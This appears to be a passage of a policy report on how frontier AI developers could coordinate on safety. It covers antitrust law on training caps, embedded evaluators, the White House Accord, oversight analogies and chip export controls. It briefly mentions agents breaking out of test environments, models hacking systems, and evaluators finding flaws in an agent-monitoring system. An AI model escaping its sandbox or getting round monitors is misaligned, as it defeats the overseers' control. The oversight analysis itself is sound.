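The European Union has a similar ban with a more explicit way out. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", which describes a cap on training almost exactly. Article 101(3) then exempts an agreement if the companies can prove four things:

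1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It leaves the companies competing over a substantial part of the market.

Safety fits into this test more easily than into the American one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, cleaner air can count as a benefit if the consumers who pay for it are among those who breathe it. By the same reasoning, preventing an AI disaster could count as a benefit because AI users would be among those protected. The companies would still have to argue that slowing technical development promotes technical progress, and that no milder restriction would be enough. If they failed, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if they had an American exemption.

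### Incident data, tests and a training cap

Sharing incident data is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's AI company is not on the list. The paper also notes that the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works.

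Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and the outcome depends heavily on what else the companies share. A warning that a certain kind of agent breaks out of its test environment is useful to everyone. If the warning also gives the model's launch date, rivals can use it to time their own releases. In 2014 the Justice Department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which businesses would share anonymous reports of cyberattacks. The department would probably not challenge an AI version with the same precautions either.

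Anonymity is harder to arrange among five or six developers, however, and the most important incidents often involve unreleased models, which reveal how far ahead a company is. A 2026 article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive security information risks violating section 1. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty.

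A common testing standard is also usually lawful if the companies write it openly and nobody rigs it. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, rigged a vote on an American fire-safety association's model electrical code. The association was about to approve plastic conduit, so the steel companies packed its annual meeting with new members, who defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The association's rules allowed this, but a jury awarded the leading plastic producer $3.8 million, which the court tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. AI developers could similarly write a test that their own models would pass and an open-weight rival's would fail.

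The consequence of failing the test matters more than the test itself. The standard only provides information if each company decides for itself what to do with a model that fails, but companies that all promise not to release such a model have agreed to limit output.

Felstead examines a cap on training using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, the others pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the model meets a safety threshold. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, section 1 raises little concern, but no company can rely on the others to pause. A signed agreement between the companies risks being automatically illegal. A middle option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend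 than a signed agreement, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

Felstead's most awkward point is that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. The problem is the same whether the companies cap compute, loss or benchmark scores. Customers also pay for access to new models, which is the subject of a lawsuit already in court. That weakens the argument the companies might make that a cap on training does not limit output because they could go on selling the models they have.

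### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They say slower AI development makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

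On the public facts, the claim looks weak. The executives agreed with an essay, but they named no limit or date, and nobody made a promise in exchange for a rival's. Federal courts dismiss conspiracy claims early unless the facts suggest an actual agreement rather than merely similar behavior. The plaintiffs can cite the delays at OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November, but the companies acted two months apart and gave their own reasons. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand private messages between the companies, which would probably make the companies' lawyers more cautious about further talks. No ruling had been reported by early December.

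### Routes that need no new law

Companies have several lawful ways to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the dispute over a waiver makes joint safety work look more restricted than it is. That is true of incident data and testing, but much less true of a cap on computing.

| Route | Who can still sue under US antitrust law | Could it cover a training cap? |
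|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | Anyone who can prove a hidden agreement | Yes, but rivals need not follow |
| Justice Department review letter | Customers, states and the FTC | Only if the department approves, and with little protection |
| Research and standards statutes | Anyone, though often for single damages only | No |
| Section 708 agreement | Anyone, but the companies have a strong defence | Probably, if the government sponsors it |
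| New statutory exemption | Depends on the text | Yes, if Congress chooses |
| Government order | Nobody, for obeying it | Yes |

Unilateral commitments are safest when they are unconditional, like Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic also made a conditional offer in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has treated a conditional offer as an invitation to collude even though the rival had not accepted it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call on what terms the company would end a price war. Valassis settled the case in 2006. Anthropic can say that its offer concerns safety and not prices, but the offer has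 the same conditional form.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds a private plaintiff, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

General guidelines would have the same limit, and at present there are none. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the work was still under way in July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, another free-market think tank, wants them to presume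 that genuine joint research on AI helps competition if the partners keep to work such as research, testing and validation. Granting either request would help companies run shared tests but would do little for an agreement to cap computing.

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to genuine research ventures, and partners who notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose. In the example above, that would cut damages from $720 million to $240 million. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The research law excludes most agreements that restrict what partners may research outside the venture. Developers could use it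 to build a shared test for dangerous capabilities, but not to stop one another from training models.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government invite rival companies to cooperate on a problem of national defence. An official sponsors the agreement and certifies that it is necessary. After consulting the head of the FTC, the attorney general must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires after five years unless they renew it.

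In return, the companies get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, unless their purpose was to break the antitrust laws. A related defence covers some breaches of contract, which would matter to a developer that had already promised customers a new model. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes the section as allowing coordination that might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law.

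Section 708 is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among the few provisions with no expiry date. Most of the Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it again, including the definition of "national defense". That definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would easily cover a swarm of agents attacking the internet. If it lapsed, a sponsor's legal position would be less certain.

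The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the section during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and hospitals soon ran short of masks and gowns. FEMA drew up a voluntary agreement so that competing manufacturers and distributors could plan together who should get what. The agreement took effect on 17 August, five months after the declaration, and the first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. Later plans covered drugs, test kits and other supplies.

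Review letters filled part of the gap. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days, and on 4 April the department cleared five medical distributors to work with the government on supplies. Companies in an AI emergency could not wait even a week, so the government would have to approve a standby agreement in advance. If officials began in January 2027 and took five months, as FEMA did, they would finish in about June.

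An AI agreement would also be unusual because it would use section 708 to limit an activity. FEMA wanted more masks in the right places, and the Maritime Administration's standing agreements secure ships and tankers for the military. The wording of section 708 seems to allow a training cap, provided the attorney general makes the finding, but a plaintiff would certainly test that in court.

### The debate over a waiver

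In September Amodei wrote, without naming section 708, that the government should mediate between the companies or at least enable their discussions, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. The two positions are compatible, because embedded evaluators, incident reports and shared tests need no waiver, but the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei also wants almost certainly need one. A waiver from the Justice Department alone would be little more than a promise that the department won't sue. To stop customers from suing, the companies need section 708 or an act of Congress.

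The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, preferably through review letters or advisory opinions. One argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and that the government should regulate them in advance. Another would consider both an exemption and guidance for any explicit coordination, because the alternative was "a slippery slope".

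The panel's disagreement over the 1978 engineers' case matters more for a cap than for sharing tests. One expert thought the general rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the 1978 ruling arguably forbids them to do so. The Supreme Court's record suggests the second expert is right. If so, guidance can make companies more comfortable about sharing tests but cannot make a cap lawful.

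Congress has passed narrow antitrust exemptions before. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but does not let them fix prices or divide markets. Felstead suggested it as a model for AI in a March article for Lawfare. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The idea has been less well received since September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history.

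Frontier developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a statute that required all of them to stop at a given capability threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The government must require the limit, not just approve of it. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies which had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price could not defend themselves by saying that federal officials knew and approved. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it gives its signatories no immunity if they use it to agree on limits.

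### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Many objectors think the companies want protection from competition more than from AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration has dismissed the bid with that phrase. It describes the bid as a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

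The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would save developers money even if AI were safe. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research and training, an agreement that let every developer cut that kind of spending by a fifth would save OpenAI alone $5 billion a year without putting it behind its rivals. A company's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

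Carmakers have abused this kind of cooperation at least once. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three could clean it better than the law required, but they had agreed not to compete on doing so. The US Justice Department had sued American carmakers in 1969, alleging that they used a joint research programme on exhaust controls to delay introducing them. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In both cases, the authorities accused competitors of agreeing to limit their pollution controls. AI developers with a common testing standard could similarly agree not to test more thoroughly than it requires, and an exemption should expressly rule out such an agreement.

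The "moat" charge applies to some proposals more than others. A fixed cap on capability would stop the leaders first and let weaker rivals catch up. Expensive compulsory tests, or a limit on each company's rate of progress, would protect the leaders much more.

These dangers are a strong argument against a broad exemption that would let the companies meet without officials present, but a weaker one against section 708, which already requires official attendance, written records and an expiry date. The sponsor could also forbid any discussion of prices and open the agreement to every developer. But the attorney general would have to find such an agreement necessary, and serves an administration that regards the whole idea as a way for established companies to keep out competitors.

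Congress usually passes the defence bill in December, so that bill is the quickest way to enact a narrow exemption, if sponsors can revive one. The agencies could publish new guidelines at any time but have set no public date. An attorney general could make the section 708 finding without waiting for Congress or the agencies. If the current attorney general does not, one appointed by the next administration could do so after it takes office in January 2029.

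## Checking companies from the inside

If OpenAI and Anthropic ever agree on a limit, each will want proof that the other is keeping to it, and most of that proof is on the other's computers. In autumn 2026 both companies let in outside evaluators, and six companies promised President Trump that they would hire auditors. These outsiders see far more than the public does and can publish some of it, but they cannot make a company fix the problems they find.

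### The steps of a check

An inside check begins with its scope, the question the evaluators have to answer. "Did any training run go below a loss of 0.70?" has a definite answer, unlike "Is the company being careful?" The scope also determines what the evaluators will miss. If they are only allowed to test finished models, they won't notice a training run that nobody mentions to them.

To confirm that a company is keeping to a limit on loss, inspectors would have to read the training code, run the test themselves and see a list of every large job on the company's chips, since the company could show them a run that meets the limit and hide one that doesn't. They should also choose for themselves which logs to read and which staff to interview.

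Evaluators are independent when they have nothing to lose by reporting bad news. Owning shares in the company or earning consulting fees from it is an obvious conflict of interest. Access can create one too, because evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can end their access.

The parties also have to decide who sees the results. A private report lets a company admit faults without embarrassment, but rivals and governments learn nothing from it. If the results show a problem, someone has to set a deadline for fixing it, check that it was fixed, and penalize the company if it did nothing.

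METR piloted most of these steps at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR reported privately to each company and, after the companies approved what it could disclose, published a joint report. The pilot had no step for enforcing repairs.

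### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's

The autumn arrangements are meant to last longer. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

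OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from the models and the company's safety practices | Agreed with each assessor |
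| Access | Continuing, much like an employee's | Embedded, within the agreed scope |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic | Spread over four organisations |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish, and Anthropic decides what to change | Assessors can publish, and OpenAI decides what to change |

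Evaluators with wide access can follow a lead from a training log to the engineer who wrote it. OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to do that, and all four could miss a problem that falls between their scopes. But OpenAI would find it harder to silence four organisations than one. The right to ask for delays could matter more than it seems, because if OpenAI replaces its internal models as often as Anthropic does, a report delayed by two months may describe an outdated model.

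METR's presence in both companies is useful for a joint limit because METR could compare their figures without showing either company the other's, much like the common auditor in Felstead's middle option for a lawful pause. But METR would also hold the secrets of two rivals, which would make it a target for theft.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is a poor check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

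Some of the other evaluators have business ties to AI companies. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who depend on it financially or operationally, yet one of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also invested that year in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. None of this proves bias, but auditors of company accounts work under rules on such ties, while AI evaluators are so far subject only to the companies' own criteria.

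### What the evaluators have found

Inside access has already exposed problems that outsiders could not have found. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

METR has also seen how a company's private account can differ from its public one. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than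 two". The difference is tiny, but companies would dispute differences like this if a legal limit depended on the number.

The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was done from inside the company. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was entitled to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, which is when a second opinion would help.

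Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, since a detailed account of how the company speeds up its research would help every rival do the same. But those rivals would also need convincing that Anthropic was keeping to a limit. A government official with the right clearance could read the full version, or a rival could trust an evaluator that works in both companies. For now, the public has to rely on METR's account of the full version.

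The best example so far of a company responding to criticism came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research and found the original evidence insufficient. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, saying it expected the public report to change accordingly. Anthropic responded by improving its argument, but nobody has yet seen what it would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to go on using.

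### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is broader than either company's arrangement and much less detailed. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

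1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
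4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company corrects the problems they identify.

On paper, this is better than the evaluators' contracts in one respect, because the fourth layer makes someone responsible for repairs, but that responsibility falls to the company's own board. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and its text suggests only that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign.

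The White House published the Accord's first dates on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety team inside the company to watch over its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
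| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The promises are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, and its auditor may only be checking that it follows them. The Accord does not settle who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

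The government has one indirect way to enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a false public statement about an outside audit might qualify. This power would cover a company that lied about having an auditor, but probably not one that hired a bad auditor or ignored its auditor's findings. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force.

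### Bank examiners

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest ones. Federal law entitles the examiners to see the bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them. A senior examiner who leaves may not take a paid job at that bank for a year. Banks fund this supervision through compulsory fees, so industry money does not by itself make a supervisor dependent on the industry.

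Continuing supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve. The attention varied because supervisors spend extra hours on the largest banks in their own district, and a bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, yet they grew just as fast and were just as profitable. This should encourage AI companies that fear inspection will make them fall behind their competitors, although bad loans are much easier to recognise than a misaligned model.

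Supervision can go wrong even when supervisors have legal powers, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve was its main federal supervisor, and Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review that came out seven weeks later. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

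Supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates when they examined it in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. Those weaknesses later contributed to the bank's collapse. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement on the bank's wider problems, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion.

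The supervisors had access and legal authority, and had correctly identified many of the faults, but they were too slow to insist on repairs. AI evaluators would have to be much faster, because at Anthropic's recent pace a company could build several new models in seven months. They also lack the Fed's authority to require repairs. However, METR can at least tell the public that something is wrong. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, so customers and investors did not know about the 31 findings.

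### Nuclear plants and their insurers

American nuclear operators built a system that relies much more on peers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work. The team gives the plant a grade, which INPO doesn't publish, but the chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual meeting.

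The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that title.

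Rees also describes a company that did not care about its grades. INPO had criticised its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO pressed the owner's board for changes at the top and the company's leaders left.

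The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick. Neither INPO's teams nor the regulator's resident inspectors had caught it. Still, American reactors rose from less than 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, along with tighter regulation and the sale of weak plants to better operators.

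| Support | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of entry | Yes | Yes, for the regulator | Not in the US; the European Commission can evaluate models |
| Legal power to order repairs | Yes, but often slow | Yes | No general power in the US; some in the EU |
| Insurer that rewards good inspections | Riskier banks pay more for deposit insurance | Yes | No industry-wide insurer |
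| Shared liability | Partly, through the deposit insurance fund | Yes | No |
| Findings open to the public | No | The regulator's, but not INPO's | Some, after redaction |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the model's provider. In the United States, California comes closest to this with SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to give any evaluators access. How California implements the law will matter well beyond the state, as Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*.

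Nuclear insurance would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear insurers had a fixed set of plants, a known kind of accident and a law that capped total liability. Nobody has agreed even roughly on how large the worst AI claim could be, and in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Congress could instead start by making every frontier developer help pay the damages when one of them causes a disaster, which would give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

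A second difference, which may be harder to overcome, is that AI developers compete for the same customers. Most of the operators that founded INPO were regional monopolies, so their engineers could share clever procedures without helping a competitor. A visiting team from OpenAI would learn a great deal at Anthropic that Anthropic wants to hide. Professional evaluators avoid some of this problem, but they know less about running a frontier laboratory than the people who do it every day.

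### Who would pay for a standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. Such a body could answer Desai's question by deciding who is fit to audit and what an audit must cover. It could also combine six sets of internal standards into one. Whether it restrained the companies would depend largely on who funded it and who appointed its board, and existing American bodies differ on both.

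INPO relies on its members' dues, and its board consists mostly of their executives. This gives it expertise and influence with every chief executive, but the same structure would be an odd choice for an industry whose leaders are suspected of wanting a cartel. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers, also relies mainly on fees from the firms it regulates. But most brokers have to join by law, FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business.

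Congress went further after the energy company Enron collapsed, creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. AI auditors will probably do worse for some time, because they lack accounting's detailed rules and centuries of practice.

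Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A body with 200 evaluators at $500,000 each, to take invented figures, would cost $100 million a year, or 0.2% of what OpenAI alone committed to compute for 2026. Keeping the companies from controlling the body is harder. If they can cut its budget or leave when they dislike a finding, it will have the same weakness that Gyges sees in METR. Compulsory membership and fees would remove that weakness, but they would require an act of Congress. Any power to punish members would probably require one too, because rivals who agree to penalise one another for releasing a model run into the antitrust problem again.

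### When a check becomes a formality

Inspections can continue for years after they have stopped making a difference. The clearest sign of this is unrepaired faults. Suppose that evaluators report ten faults a quarter and the company repairs seven. It would have 12 open findings after a year and 36 after three years, more than Silicon Valley Bank had when it failed, even though each new report would make the inspectors look diligent. Companies could publish the number of open findings and the age of the oldest without revealing anything useful to rivals.

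Evaluators can also stop following up on problems. In January 2010, examiners at Wells Fargo learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about how its staff met their sales targets. The Comptroller's office later found no record that anyone had investigated properly, and the public learned the scale of the fake-accounts scandal only in 2016. At an AI company, outsiders would have reason to worry if evaluators' reports regularly appeared after the model was in use, if the redactions kept growing, or if the company narrowed an evaluator's scope soon after a critical report. They should also watch where evaluators go to work next.

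A run of clean reports is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the company is careful or that the evaluator is careless. One way to find out is to test the evaluators. A government or standards body could arrange for a few trusted employees to plant violations, such as an unlisted training run or an altered log, and count how many the evaluators found. If they found three out of ten, a clean report would mean little. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

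If the companies name their auditors by the Accord's deadline of 31 December and publish the terms, outsiders can see whether an auditor may choose what to inspect and whether the company can dismiss it for an unfavorable report. The board committees, due to meet by 31 January, could set dates for repairs. To make any of this compulsory, the Congress that convenes in January 2027 would have to turn the four layers into law and give the auditors a right of entry that a company cannot withdraw.

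## Controlling who gets AI chips

A government can try to limit AI development in other countries without their consent by refusing to supply the hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Washington designed the controls to stay ahead of China rather than to reach an agreement with it, but they still affect how much time there is for an agreement and what each side would gain from one.

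Export licences are the basic tool for controlling who gets AI chips. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Officials start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption, depending on the chip and the destination. The location of the buyer's headquarters also matters. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

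### Where a few suppliers can refuse

A few governments could stop the supply of AI chips at several stages. A refusal to supply would hurt sooner at some stages than at others, and the times below are rough estimates.

| Stage | Main suppliers | When a buyer feels a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | After years, or sooner if servicing stops too |
| Other chipmaking machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | After years, or sooner if servicing stops too |
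| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Within months |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Within months |
| Finished chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Within months |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies in many countries | Within hours |

Controls on chipmaking machines take effect slowly, but they limit the chips a country can make for years afterwards. Cloud providers are the most useful in an emergency because they could cut off a customer almost at once. They are also the hardest to coordinate because there are so many of them.

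Washington also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. It used this rule in 2020 to make TSMC stop manufacturing chips for Huawei. Allies dislike the rule, and Washington has usually tried persuasion first. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some older types as well. Their companies lose money by complying. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

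### What China may buy

The US rules now depend mainly on the chip's generation. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to export Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. For the H200, one generation older, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in January replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and chip factories may not divert capacity from American orders. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

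These terms allow large sales. BIS granted licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

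But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and far fewer seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them and expects no more of these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

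Beijing is partly responsible for the low numbers. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China has its own import licences for the H200, and that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China. So the Chinese government is also limiting how many American chips its companies install at home, though presumably to protect Chinese chipmakers rather than to slow AI down.

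### Renting instead of buying

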